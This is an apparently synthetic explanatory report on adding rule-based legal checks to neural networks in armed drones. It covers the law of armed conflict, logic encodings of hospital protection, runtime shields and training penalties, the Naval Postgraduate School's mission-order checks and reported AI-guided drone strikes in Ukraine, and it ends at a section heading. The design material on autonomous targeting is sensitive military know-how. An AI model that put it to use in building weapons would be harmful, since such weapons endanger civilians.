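# Rule-based legal checks on neural networks in military robots

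## What the law requires of an attack, and where rules can be added to a neural system

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, is the international law that limits how armed forces may fight. Rule-based legal checks are explicit rules in a military robot's software, meant to block actions that this law forbids. Designers propose them for robots that rely on neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples to recognise objects or choose actions. Nobody writes down the steps by which a trained network reaches its answer, and they are hard to work out afterwards, but a lawyer or commander can read a rule before the robot is used.

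### The law on attacks

The main written source of the law on attacks is the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, adopted in 1977 and known as Additional Protocol I. Russia and Ukraine are parties to it. The United States signed but never ratified it, but is still bound by customary law, which also contains rules on the conduct of hostilities and applies to states whether or not they joined the treaty. According to the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), these customary rules cover civil wars as well as wars between states.

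Under the principle of distinction in Article 48, the parties to a conflict must distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and attack only combatants and military objectives. Article 51 protects civilians from attack except while they take a direct part in the fighting. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank meets the first condition by its nature. A school can meet it while soldiers are using it, so a school that is a lawful target may become protected again the same day.

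If doubt remains about whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires the attacker to presume that they are. Article 52 contains a similar presumption for places such as houses and schools. Article 12 separately protects hospitals. Under Article 13, they lose that protection only if someone uses them, outside their humanitarian work, to harm the enemy and a warning to stop is ignored.

Proportionality applies once the target itself is lawful. Articles 51 and 57 forbid an attack if the expected incidental harm (death or injury to civilians, or damage to civilian objects) would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker expects. Both are forecasts, so an attack's lawfulness depends on what the commander could reasonably expect beforehand, whether it then kills civilians or, by luck, nobody. The treaty sets no numerical threshold for "excessive"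 and no formula for weighing lives against military gain.

Article 57 adds the duty to take precautions. According to the ICRC's *Precautions in attack*, those who plan or decide on an attack must verify that the objective is lawful, choose weapons and tactics that avoid or minimise civilian losses, and refrain from an attack that would cause disproportionate losses. They must give advance warning unless circumstances do not permit. If they can choose between objectives, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. They must also cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that the law prohibits it.

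The duty to cancel extends the article's requirements over time. A speaker at a 2021 roundtable of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in Sanremo said that the obligation to take precautions is continuous, usually lasting until the attack is carried out and sometimes through it (IIHL, 2021). The speaker said the duty applies to people who have both the authority and the practical ability to take precautions. An officer with the authority to cancel a drone's attack may no longer have the practical ability to do so once the drone has lost its radio link.

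Soldiers are also protected once they are out of the fight. Article 41 forbids attacks on anyone who is in the enemy's power, who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or who is unconscious or too badly wounded or sick to defend themselves, provided that they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. Article 40 forbids ordering that there shall be no survivors, long known as declaring "no quarter". A soldier who drops a rifle to surrender can therefore become protected within a second. The ICRC considers that autonomous weapons have difficulty recognising the wounded and the surrendering, and its working paper for governments (ICRC, 2026) lists possible breaches of the ban on "no quarter" among the dangers of using such weapons against people.

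Antonio Coco, a lawyer at the University of Essex, describes in the Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025) a consensus among states that the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions apply whether a person or an AI system carries out the act. The draft text in the Geneva treaty negotiations places the obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, not on machines. A rule component is therefore a tool people use to try to meet their own duties.

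Autonomy changes when people must make legal judgments. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after a person activates it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. The weapon strikes when sensor readings match a target profile, a general description such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle, so the user does not know in advance exactly what it will hit, or when. The ICRC concludes that a commander must assess beforehand whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, across the whole area and period in which it is active. It considers this possible only under tight limits on the weapon and its surroundings. Targets like the school cause trouble because their status depends on cues that a general profile captures badly. The ICRC also finds compliance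 especially difficult in attacks on people, who can quickly gain or lose protection between the weapon's activation and the strike.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) identified three conditions for lawful use. People must be able to foresee the weapon's effects reliably enough to know whether they would break the law, keep its operation within the rules on attack, and trace its actions back to someone responsible. Explicit rules appeal to designers on all three counts because a person can examine them in advance, apply them during the mission and look them up afterwards.

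Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when its forces may use force. They are separate from the law and may be stricter than it, but not looser. For example, a commander may forbid every strike within 500 metres of a hospital, even though the law would allow some of them, but cannot make it lawful to attack a hospital that has kept its protection. Software that enforces both the law and the rules of engagement must allow an action only if both permit it. Its designers also have to keep the two separate in its records, because a strike that breaks the 500-metre order may still have been lawful. A headquarters can rewrite its rules of engagement overnight, whereas treaty law changes over decades.

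### Neural components and rule components

Hagos and Rawat (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Military Applications*, trace the two kinds of software to two research traditions of the 1950s and 1960s. Connectionist AI builds networks of simple units, and symbolic AI reasons with explicit facts and rules. Their survey gives the arithmetic of a single unit in a network, which in simplified notation is

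a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the input numbers, such as the brightness of points in an image. Each w is a weight that sets how much its input counts, b is a constant offset, and f is a fixed function that shapes the result before it passes to the next layer. Training repeatedly compares the network's final output with the right answer and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. What the network learns about trucks is spread across many weights, and no single weight represents "truck".

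A neural component in such a robot is a trained network that recognises objects, predicts outcomes or chooses actions. Its inputs and outputs are numbers. A network that recognises objects might mark a region of the camera image and assign it 0.91 for "military truck" and 0.06 for "bus", while one that chooses actions might output a turn rate or a score for each available manoeuvre. Networks cope well with variety, and can recognise a truck half hidden by trees, at dusk, from an angle no programmer thought to describe. But the output includes no reason for the 0.91, so an officer can't learn from it why the object was classified as a truck rather than a bus.

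A rule component is explicit logic, written or approved by people, that tests a proposed action before or while the robot carries it out. It works on predicates, which are statements that must be judged true, false or probable. A simple rule might permit a strike only if three predicates hold: the target is a military vehicle, the target is inside the permitted zone, and no hospital lies within the weapon's blast radius. If there is a hospital within that radius, the component blocks the strike and can record which condition failed. A record of the facts and rules behind a permission or veto is called a trace. The rule always gives the same result for the same facts, and a lawyer can dispute its wording without knowing how to program.

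The rule cannot establish whether the object on the road is a military vehicle, and nobody has managed to write that test by hand in terms of pixels. Designers therefore combine the rule with a neural network in a hybrid architecture, which the research literature calls neuro-symbolic. Hagos and Rawat represent this by wrapping the unit above in a second function, y = g(a, z), where z is a piece of symbolic information or a rule and g combines it with the network's output. They note that g can take very different forms. It might adjust a score slightly or overrule the network altogether, and these are very different for legal purposes. For autonomous weapons, they outline a system in which neural components handle perception and learning while symbolic reasoning handles the higher-level decisions.

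Errors in the network's output pass into the rules. Suppose the network labels an ambulance as a military truck. The first predicate of the rule above then evaluates to true and, if the other two hold, the rule permits the strike, even though every step of its logic was correct. This is a false permission, in which the rule component allows an action that the law forbids. The opposite error, a false veto, blocks an action that the law allows, as when the network reports a hospital where there is only a warehouse. Hagos and Rawat themselves caution that a hybrid can be complex enough to be hard to understand, which would defeat part of the purpose of building one.

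Their survey is now mainly of historical interest. It found the approach promising but little of it in service. Its leading example was Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, then in its early stages, to combine symbolic reasoning with learning from data. The other case studies were aids for human planners, not legal checks on weapons. They included a system to generate and compare courses of action for NATO commanders, and two DARPA projects to forecast how a battle might develop or an enemy might move.

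### Four places for a rule

Designers can add a rule component that checks the mission orders before launch. People set the zone, the hours, the kinds of target and the places to avoid, and software tests this plan against the rules. The advance assessment that the ICRC asks of commanders fits naturally at this stage, and a lawyer has time to read the plan. However, the check relies entirely on maps and intelligence gathered beforehand. If a family moves into an empty house after launch, the plan will still list the house as empty.

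A rule can also filter proposed actions. The neural component proposes a strike on a particular object, the rule component checks the proposal against the current facts, and only a proposal that passes reaches the weapon. The best-known published design of this kind is the "ethical governor" of the American roboticist Ronald Arkin. A filter suits decisions that come one at a time and that the robot can safely decline. Firing is the clearest case, since a drone that does not fire keeps flying.

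A flight controller issues steering commands many times a second, and an aircraft cannot simply do nothing when one is forbidden. Designers therefore apply a rule as a continuous limit on the controller, using a component called a runtime shield. Unlike a filter, which only has to refuse commands, a shield must always have a permitted alternative ready. It monitors commands during operation and replaces any that would break a rule, for example by substituting a gentler turn that keeps the drone on the right side of a boundary.

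The remaining place is training. Designers add a penalty for breaking the rules to the error that training tries to shrink:

total error = task error + λ × rule violations

The number λ (lambda) sets how heavily a violation counts. A network trained this way will usually propose fewer forbidden actions, so a later filter has less to block. But the penalty applies only during training. When the drone is operating, the network turns camera input into an action without checking that action against the rule.

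The penalty also allows forbidden strikes to be offset by fewer errors of other kinds. If λ makes one forbidden strike add as much to the error as ten missed targets, then a network that commits one forbidden strike and thereby avoids eleven misses has a lower total error than a network that commits none. Training minimises that total across the practice scenes, so a network can do well on them overall and still break the rule in any single scene, especially one unlike any in the practice set. Because the rule survives only as a tendency spread over the weights, it leaves no trace to inspect afterwards, and engineers would have to retrain the network, rather than edit a line of text, when headquarters changes the rules of engagement.

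A designer can put rules in all four places in one machine, and each place covers different failures. For example, a plan check catches a badly drawn zone, and a filter catches a bad shot inside a well-drawn one.

### The convoy

From here on, this report uses one invented example. An armed drone is flying in a zone where its orders permit attacks. It finds an enemy convoy between a hospital, an apartment building and a stationary taxi.

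### Neural targeting in Ukraine in late 2026

Neural networks already guide weapons in the war between Russia and Ukraine, mostly in a limited role. Both armies use what drone crews call "last mile" guidance: a remote pilot picks the target, then software locks on and steers the final approach. Under the ICRC's definition that is not an autonomous weapon, because a person selected the target. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* ("Russia's autonomous long-range weapons", 2026), a study by the Ukrainian outlet AIN with the Molfar Intelligence Institute, describes the same function in Russian long-range drones and missiles, which lock on automatically and keep homing after they lose contact with the operator. It also cites Ukrainian intelligence reports of newer models that can search for and choose targets themselves.

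The best-documented case of a machine making the final choice of target dates from July 6, 2026. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reported for The New York Times that a small Russian drone flew towards a gas station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian officers and drone experts said operators had programmed the drone to reach the gas station and then pick its exact target by itself, most likely propane tanks, which it had learned to recognise. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington said these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system.

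The evidence is physical but comes from one side of the war. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the same investigation, reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas, flew in a group of about six without any radio signal, and carried Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars each. The module's memory was not encrypted, and Ukrainian experts said they had found terrain images for navigation in it, along with code showing which types of target the drone had learned to attack. Reporters photographed modules from two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. These findings make a human pilot very unlikely, but they are weaker evidence of how much the drone decided. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute described it as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects."

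Ukrainian forces were also testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently, according to the former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov. Meduza noted that no deaths had been reported from those attacks. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), an opinion article, describes a test about two years earlier in which, according to the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, ten autonomous drones struck a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two combatants. He said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." If his account is accurate, the only limit on the attack was the choice of area before launch. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* relayed a 2025 Wall Street Journal account of three Ukrainian drones that coordinated the timing of a strike on a Russian position between themselves.

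None of these accounts mentions software that tests a strike against the law of armed conflict. The Ukrainian experts described finding a route and a list of target types in the Zaporizhzhia module. The older autonomous weapons that the ICRC describes, such as the guns that defend ships against incoming missiles, stay within the law by other means. Militaries mostly aim them at missiles, radars and warships, use them where civilians are absent, and keep an operator watching who can call off the attack.

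No published manual, technical specification or weapons review (the legal examination that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons) documents a legal rule component in a fielded weapon. This is weak evidence that none exists, since armies seldom publish their targeting software, but it means outsiders can examine only designs and simulations. The Zaporizhzhia case also suggests a limit that better engineering would not remove. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming these drones at civilian objects such as fuel pumps and propane tanks. The people who chose those targets would also have written or approved any rules on board.

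## Writing the law and the mission orders as rules a machine can test

Article 13 of Additional Protocol I sets out when a hospital loses its protection from attack. A rule component can use the article only after someone translates its sentences into formulas, which requires settling points that the treaty leaves to the reader's judgement. Some researchers have worked on encoding law and ethical codes this way. A group at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, has instead encoded mission orders, so that software can check them before launch.

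### Forbidden, permitted, obligatory

Ordinary logic handles statements that are true or false, such as "this building is a hospital". Deontic logic adds symbols for what someone must, may or must not do. O(a) means that action a is obligatory, F(a) that it is forbidden and P(a) that it is permitted. Any one of the three is enough to define the others. With ¬ for "not":

F(a) = O(¬a)

P(a) = ¬F(a)

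An action is forbidden if refraining from it is obligatory, and permitted if it is not forbidden. But in software, "permitted" can mean either that the program found no proof that the action is forbidden or that it found a proof that the action is allowed. If a missing fact prevents both proofs, the action is permitted in the first sense but not in the second.

The simplest encoding of the hospital rule is a flat prohibition:

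hospital(x) → F(attack(x))

The arrow means "if … then", and x stands for any place. This version needs only one predicate, but it misstates the law by leaving out Article 13's exception for misuse that continues after a warning. Because it is stricter than the law, it will sometimes cause a false veto. It causes a false permission only if nobody recognises the hospital as one. A commander could lawfully adopt it as a rule of engagement, and many probably should.

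Suppose a programmer simply adds the exception as another formula, with ∧ for "and":

hospital(x) ∧ misused(x) ∧ warned(x) ∧ unheeded(x) → ¬F(attack(x))

If a hospital meets all these conditions, the two formulas together imply that attacking it is both forbidden and not forbidden. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the program could then derive that it may attack the apartment building next door.

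The programmer could instead write the exception into the prohibition, so that it reads "if x is a hospital and the exception does not apply, attacking x is forbidden". That removes the contradiction, but the program must now prove that the exception does not apply before it can derive the prohibition. It can't do this without information on misuse or warnings, so a filter that allows everything it cannot prove forbidden would allow the strike.

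### Rules that give way to exceptions

A defeasible rule holds unless a stronger rule defeats it. DARPA's *Human-AI Communication for Deontic Reasoning Devops (CODORD)*, a call for research proposals issued in 2024, requires a logical language with this feature, because it lets authors state rules and their exceptions separately and clearly. With ⇒ for a defeasible "if … then", the hospital rule becomes:

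Protection: hospital(x) ⇒ protected(x)

Loss of protection: hospital(x) ∧ misused(x) ∧ warned(x) ∧ unheeded(x) ⇒ ¬protected(x)

Priority: Loss of protection > Protection

Prohibition: protected(x) → F(attack(x))

The loss rule establishes only that the hospital has lost its special protection. It does not establish P(attack(x)), because the hospital must still qualify as a military objective, and the attack must still satisfy proportionality and precautions. A programmer who encoded loss of protection as permission to attack would skip these tests and create a false permission.

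Suppose a mortar starts firing from the courtyard of the hospital beside the convoy. The program derives that the building is protected because it is a hospital, then checks the loss rule. Misuse may be established, but there is no record of a warning, so the rule does not apply and the strike stays forbidden. An officer then broadcasts a warning with a time limit, the limit passes, and the mortar is still firing. Once someone has entered these facts, the loss rule applies and defeats the protection rule. New facts have removed an earlier conclusion, which can't happen in classical logic but is common in legal argument.

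The program treated the absence of a recorded warning as the absence of a warning. Logicians call this default negation, which means taking a statement as false because the program cannot show that it is true. Explicit negation requires positive evidence that the statement is false. Default negation is safe for warned(x), because a missing record leaves the protection in place. It is dangerous for hospital(x), because a clinic that opened last week and appears on no map would count as "not a hospital". The rule for hospitals should therefore use explicit negation and forbid the strike until someone has established that the building is not a medical facility. The choice between the two takes one symbol in the program and determines whether gaps in the data produce false vetoes or false permissions.

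### What someone has to establish

Each of the four predicates in the loss rule is shorthand for more detailed ones. "Misused" alone covers several questions, because Article 13 lists things that do not count as harmful acts. Staff may carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients, sentries may guard the building, weapons taken from the wounded may still be inside, and soldiers may be there for medical reasons. An armed man at the door is therefore only weak evidence of misuse. The table sorts the underlying predicates by where an answer could come from.

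| Predicate | Where an answer could come from | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The aim point lies on this building | Sensor | Jamming shifts the drone's estimate of its position |
| A weapon is firing from the building | Sensor | The mortar stands in the yard next door |
| The time limit has run out | Clock | Nobody entered the limit, or entered it wrongly |
| The building is a hospital | Intelligence, sometimes a visible emblem | A makeshift clinic shows no emblem |
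| The soldiers inside are fighting, not being treated | Intelligence | Both groups are present |
| The warning reached the people in charge | Intelligence | The broadcast went out, but nobody heard it |
| The acts are harmful to the enemy | Judgement | The activity is an observation post or a radio, not a gun |
| The acts fall outside the hospital's humanitarian function | Judgement | One generator powers both the wards and a command post |
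| The time limit was reasonable | Judgement | Moving intensive-care patients takes longer than the limit |
| The hospital ignored the warning | Judgement | The firing stops, then starts again |

A neural component could help with the sensor rows and with reading an emblem, but it is of little use for the rest, which depend on records, human sources or a legal view. The requirement of a warning may not be absolute. Article 13 calls for a time limit only "whenever appropriate", and many lawyers accept that soldiers under heavy fire from a hospital may shoot back at once. Whoever encodes the rule has to decide whether to include this exception. Leaving it out is the cautious choice for a drone with no crew to defend.

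Legal theorists call terms such as "harmful" and "reasonable" open-textured, meaning that they have both clear and disputed cases and no definition written in advance settles them all. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) works through an example. Civilians lose protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, and one test for "direct" is whether the civilian's act causes the harm in a single causal step. In an AI-mediated cyber operation, the system's own decisions can come between the act and the damage. The act then fails the test, and the civilian is by default put in the same category as scientists and weapons workers, which the paper considers at odds with the purpose of the rules. A programmer who encoded "direct part" as "one causal step" would be following respectable guidance but would get the wrong answer in a case its writers did not have in mind.

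An encoder can replace an open-textured term with a list of concrete signs, such as "a weapon has fired from the building within the last ten minutes". Software can test for these signs, but it will miss harmful acts that are not on the list and flag some innocent ones. The encoder can also leave the term as a blank that a named officer must fill in. This keeps the legal judgement with a person, but the rule cannot run until the officer does so. The blank seems clearly better for terms that lift legal protection, because an error can lead to the destruction of a hospital, while a delay in most cases leads at worst to a missed strike.

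### Conflicts, changes and who may edit

Rules from different sources can also collide. Suppose the hospital has lost its protection under the law, but the commander's order against strikes within 500 metres of any hospital still stands. The loss rule must defeat the protection rule without defeating the order. The safest structure keeps the priorities inside each body of rules and then requires both to agree:

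P(a) only if P_law(a) ∧ P_orders(a)

Lawyers traditionally rank specific rules above general ones, rules from a higher authority above those from a lower one, and later rules above earlier ones. A programmer can turn each principle into a priority, but ranking later rules above earlier ones is safe only among the mission orders, because new rules of engagement replace the previous ones but not the treaty. If two rules conflict and nobody has ranked them, a cautious reasoning program draws neither conclusion, and the weapon should then hold fire or refer the question to a person.

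Prohibitions rarely conflict, because a drone can obey any number of them by doing nothing. Obligations are harder to reconcile with other rules. An order to defend a merchant ship can conflict with a ban on firing near lifeboats, and a drone that does nothing then disobeys the order. The RAIR Lab, an American university laboratory that builds robots with moral rules, has demonstrated a robot that looks for a creative way to satisfy competing obligations, such as dividing a medical kit in half, and has to choose between them if it finds none.

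Changing an order can be as simple as editing one number, for example to widen the 500-metre zone to 800, and rerunning the checks. Getting the change to a drone already in the air is harder. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering AI systems under machine-readable legal instruments, with software that tests each act against the law in force at that moment, and extends the idea to military mission plans. The paper only proposes an architecture, and it lists formal specification and empirical validation among the open questions. Even with such a system, a drone that has lost its radio link could not receive the new rule. Designers can partly allow for this by giving each set of orders an expiry time, after which only a stricter default applies.

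*"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025) describes how US Army units write their own rules of engagement, which judge advocates, the army's lawyers, review and update for consistency with the law of armed conflict. Responsibility for editing a rule base could be divided in the same way. Commanders would change the orders with a lawyer's approval, a central legal office would control the encoded law, and engineers would change neither alone. These controls matter more when the rules are defeasible, because a new exception can overturn seemingly unrelated conclusions. After every edit, someone has to rerun a set of test cases with known answers and check what changed.

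### Proof before action

*Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) makes the most developed argument for putting such logic inside a robot. It proposes that robots "only perform actions that can be proved ethically permissible" in a deontic logic that people have chosen. Under this standard, a missing fact normally blocks the action because the proof can't be completed without it.

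Bringsjord and colleagues start with an ethical code in plain English. Experts translate the code into formulas, then add neutral concepts, such as times, events and actions, and facts about the setting, such as a hospital's floor plan. A theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, uses all this to try to derive that the proposed action is permissible. The robot should take only permissible actions and perform every obligatory one, except where obligations tie or conflict. If the logic cannot settle a case, a human examines it with an interactive reasoning tool. The researchers also insist on natural deduction, a style of proof that works from suppositions as a mathematician would, because many automatic provers generate proofs that are nearly unreadable.

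They prefer proof to testing mainly because they think it gives more reason to trust the robot. Tests show only that the robot behaved well in the cases tried, whereas a proof covers every case its premises describe. But the premises can be false. If an ambulance is mislabelled, a proof that relies on the label can reach the wrong conclusion. The wartime part of the code also lacks detail. It must say that non-combatants are not to be harmed "save perhaps for certain very special cases", but most of the law on attacks is about those cases.

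The paper's example is an intensive care unit. Later work added symbols for what an agent believes and intends, and *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) used them to encode that ethical doctrine, which can excuse harm someone foresees but does not intend. Bringsjord's RAIR Lab built two reasoning programs for this logic and a parser that translates a subset of English into it. *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* sets out the layers of the design on a Nao, a small commercial humanoid robot, but none of this work involved a test on a weapon.

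A more expressive logic makes it harder to guarantee an answer. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, constructed a case in which one of two choices is clearly better but no algorithm can work out which. They based it on the halting problem, Alan Turing's result that no program can decide for every other program whether it will ever finish. They admit that the case is artificial, and a time limit deals with the practical danger if the machine may not strike unless it proves within two seconds that the strike is permitted. Designers can also use a more limited logic. *Deontic Logic for Human Reasoning* (2014) translates deontic logic into description logic, a more restricted family in which a theorem prover can decide every question. DARPA's call requires that computing time grow no faster than a fixed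 power of the problem's size.

### Language models as drafters

DARPA says the high cost of having trained logicians write rules by hand has kept automated deontic reasoning out of practical use. Its CODORD programme, planned to run for two years from February 2025, pays teams to have AI models write the first draft. A person enters a sentence or short passage of English, the software generates one or a few logical statements, and people then review, test and modify them. Grosof (2024), who managed the programme, called automatic conversion to complex logic "exploratory" in a presentation for applicants, *Human-AI Communication for Deontic Reasoning Devops (CODORD)*, and asked whether it was possible at all.

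The programme's target for the first year is that the software should generate 40% of the statements that remain after human revision, with at most three times the error rate of rules written by hand. After the second year, the share should be 80%, with accuracy at least equal to the manual method and no more labour. The programme's web page, DARPA's *Disruption Opportunity*, lists applying rules of engagement "in dynamic contexts" among the intended uses for autonomous systems. One team is building an assistant called DONATELLO. According to Stony Brook University's *CS Professor Joins DARPA Initiative to Use AI for Encoding Regulatory Language*, it is meant partly for military staff who have no lawyer at hand, which fits poorly with a method that depends on expert review.

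Published results from this work concern civilian rules. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 problems on American taxes, airline baggage, immigration and housing. In one version of the test, a model reads the rules and facts and writes a program in Prolog, a logic programming language. A separate solver then runs the program. The best score on the hardest tax problems was 44.4%. Worked examples raised the score of OpenAI's o3 model on baggage fees from 18.5% to 90.8% but lowered its tax score from 44.4% to 15.2%. Many of the faulty programs returned a wrong answer without any error message.

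In a follow-up, *DAR*, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) let models search the statute with software tools instead of reading it all at once. GPT-5.2's score on the hard tax problems rose from 30% to 60%, while the score of Qwen3.5-35B, a smaller open model, fell from 34% to 11%. Developers have released stronger models since, so these scores probably understate what current ones can do.

The silent errors matter more for a weapon than the scores do. A draft of the hospital rule that left out warned(x) would run without errors and allow strikes too early. A reviewer who tested it only on hospitals that had received a warning would see nothing wrong. Tax law is also easier to test than the law of armed conflict because a tax bill can be checked against a correct figure. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does test language models on the American military's law of war and rules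 of engagement, but with multiple-choice questions. A good score shows that a model can pick the right answer, but the test does not produce rules that a lawyer could inspect or a drone could run.

### Checking the orders before launch

The Naval Postgraduate School's project avoids much of this difficulty because it does not try to encode the law of armed conflict. Its researchers assume that people will plan a lawful mission, and they check that the orders express that plan completely and without contradiction. The mission defined in the orders includes the commander's constraints, such as no-fly zones, time limits and required permissions.

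*Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) recounts that the school's first underwater robot, Phoenix, carried a separate computer in the 1990s that ran Prolog to do the job of a submarine commander. It worked, but the researchers concluded that nobody can in general prove such reasoning correct for a given mission, so for Phoenix's successor, Aries, they used a finite-state design, a fixed list of steps with fixed transitions between them. The number of routes through such a list is limited, so they could check every one.

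Planners write a mission in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language, a structured format whose vocabulary follows naval usage. Each step, or goal, specifies what the robot does next if the step succeeds, fails, or would violate a constraint. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman and Blais, 2020), a slide presentation to a Navy working group, shows part of an order to find a sailor who has fallen overboard. If the launch succeeds, the robot travels to the search area. If the launch fails or would violate a constraint, the robot goes to a step called failure diagnosis. At the search area, the robot tracks the sailor if the step succeeds, widens the search if it fails, and goes to failure diagnosis if it would violate a constraint.

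The project's main contribution to the logic is the third outcome, variously called exception, constraint or violation. According to *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2017), it can mean that finishing the step would be unethical, that time has run out, or that the robot cannot tell whether it has succeeded. If a step could only succeed or fail, "no pirates found" and "pirates found, but firing would break an order" would lead to the same next step. With the third outcome, a planner can send the robot on to another search area in the first case and make it ask for instructions in the second.

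Software then translates the orders into the Mission Execution Ontology. An ontology is a formal vocabulary of the kinds of things in a subject and the relations between them, here missions, goals, constraints, vehicles and their abilities. One important relation records that a vehicle can execute a goal, and another records that it can identify an approaching violation of a constraint. According to Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022), in *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, a reasoning program can use these relations to prove that the assigned vehicles can execute the goals, that at least one route might achieve the mission, and that no route involves a vehicle breaking a constraint.

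Engineers can also query the encoded orders. Useful queries would look for any step that uses lethal force without a commander's prior permission, and for steps that no branch leads to. A planner might draw a "request permission" step but forget to connect it, so the diagram would look safe but the robot would never request permission. The Naval Postgraduate School's project page, *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*, lists simpler queries that show the ontology's own relations, every goal with its branches, the goal a mission starts from, and any goal that can follow itself and so trap the robot in a loop. A careful reader could find the unconnected step in the list of branches. The page leaves for future work the queries that would confirm that the necessary ethical constraints are present.

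That missing check is harder than it looks because the ontology is written in the Web Ontology Language (OWL), which assumes that the recorded facts may be incomplete. Suppose the ontology requires every lethal goal to have a commander's permission, and a planner leaves one out. An OWL reasoner will infer that a permission exists but hasn't been named, rather than report an error. Brutzman and colleagues describe this general problem in the 2022 paper. They were exploring SHACL, a language for checking the data actually recorded, as a remedy, and it looks essential for permissions.

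### The four exemplar missions

The project tried its method on four naval scenarios of rising difficulty, all described in the 2020 report.

In *Sailor Overboard*, a robot helps recover a sailor close to the ship, where the crew can take manual control. In *Lifeboat Tracking*, it finds and follows a lifeboat beyond the horizon, so the orders must specify what to do when fuel runs low or the radio link drops. In *Pirate Boats Attack*, a robot overtakes small boats that are trying to seize a merchant ship and warns them. It may use lethal force only after a human has confirmed the boats' identity and ordered the attack.

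*Hospital Ship EM Decoy* comes closest to the hospital rule. An enemy makes a hospital ship appear to emit a warship's electronic signals, hoping to provoke an attack on it. The researchers wrote two sets of orders for the defending robots. Under the first, the robots counterattack as soon as they detect the signals, and commit a war crime. Under the second, they must compare the signals with other information about the ship, and a human must confirm its identity and give permission to fire. When permission does not come, the robots report the threat and search for whoever is behind it. In the terms of the table above, robots following the first set of orders treat one sensor reading as if it settled every question about misuse, warning and response.

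The comparison is an illustration rather than an experiment, because the researchers wrote both the deception and the orders that defeat it. It still shows that a mission diagram can reveal a legal failure that an officer could catch before launch.

The evidence for the rest is uneven. The project page has orders, query results, and Lisp and Prolog test programs for every scenario, including both versions of the hospital ship scenario. The 2020 report describes people stepping through a simulated eight-phase version of *Sailor Overboard* and choosing the outcomes by hand. Later that year, a developer, Jon Cefalu, demonstrated a Python program that could run through all the variations of a mission and detect loops. The school's simulator displayed the layouts of all four missions, but according to the report, all four still needed full demonstrations, including the ethical validation. Phoenix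 and Aries went to sea without these ethical constraints in their software, and the report leaves field trials of the method to future work.

These checks used no neural component either. Brutzman, Blais and Wu accept that machine learning may help identify ships from noisy sensor data, if "carefully applied", but consider it unsuitable for following rules of engagement or the law of armed conflict. The method would therefore suit a hybrid architecture in which a network labels the contacts and the approved orders determine which actions are allowed for each label.

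### The commander's approval and its limits

The project keeps moral and legal authority with the commander because its researchers hold that only people can bear responsibility. The 2017 paper calls for a single, legally culpable person to answer for each mission. That person has to understand the orders, so the format is plain. As a test, Brutzman and Blais propose that an officer should be able to say that their own team could carry out the mission themselves. Orders the officer can't understand are probably badly defined and should go back to the planners. The 2020 report proposes adding a digital signature to each order so that an investigator could later establish who issued it and whether anyone had altered it.

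This is a sensible standard, but an officer can meet it without knowing enough. The diagram shows the step "identify the contact" and the branches that follow, but not how the robot identifies a ship or how often it is wrong. In the 2022 paper, Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge that the ontology does not specify when a goal counts as achieved or what amounts to an approaching violation. It also assumes that the robot can interpret its surroundings well enough to notice one. The proof that no route breaks a constraint therefore depends on the entry stating that the vehicle can identify violations, and it succeeds even if that entry is wrong.

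A check before launch also covers only the situations for which somebody drew a branch. In the convoy example, the planners have marked the hospital, forbidden strikes near it and required permission for any target outside a list of military vehicles. Every query passes. After launch, medical staff move their patients from the damaged hospital to the ground floor of the apartment building. The hospital constraint and the hospital's location in the orders are now both out of date. The violation branch is still correctly connected, but the drone will take it only if something on board recognises the apartment building as a place that treats the wounded.

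## Turning what a neural network sees into facts the rules can use

Once the drone is in the air, most new facts for its rules come from the camera. Several pieces of software convert the picture into predicates, and each discards information that the rules cannot recover.

### From image to predicate

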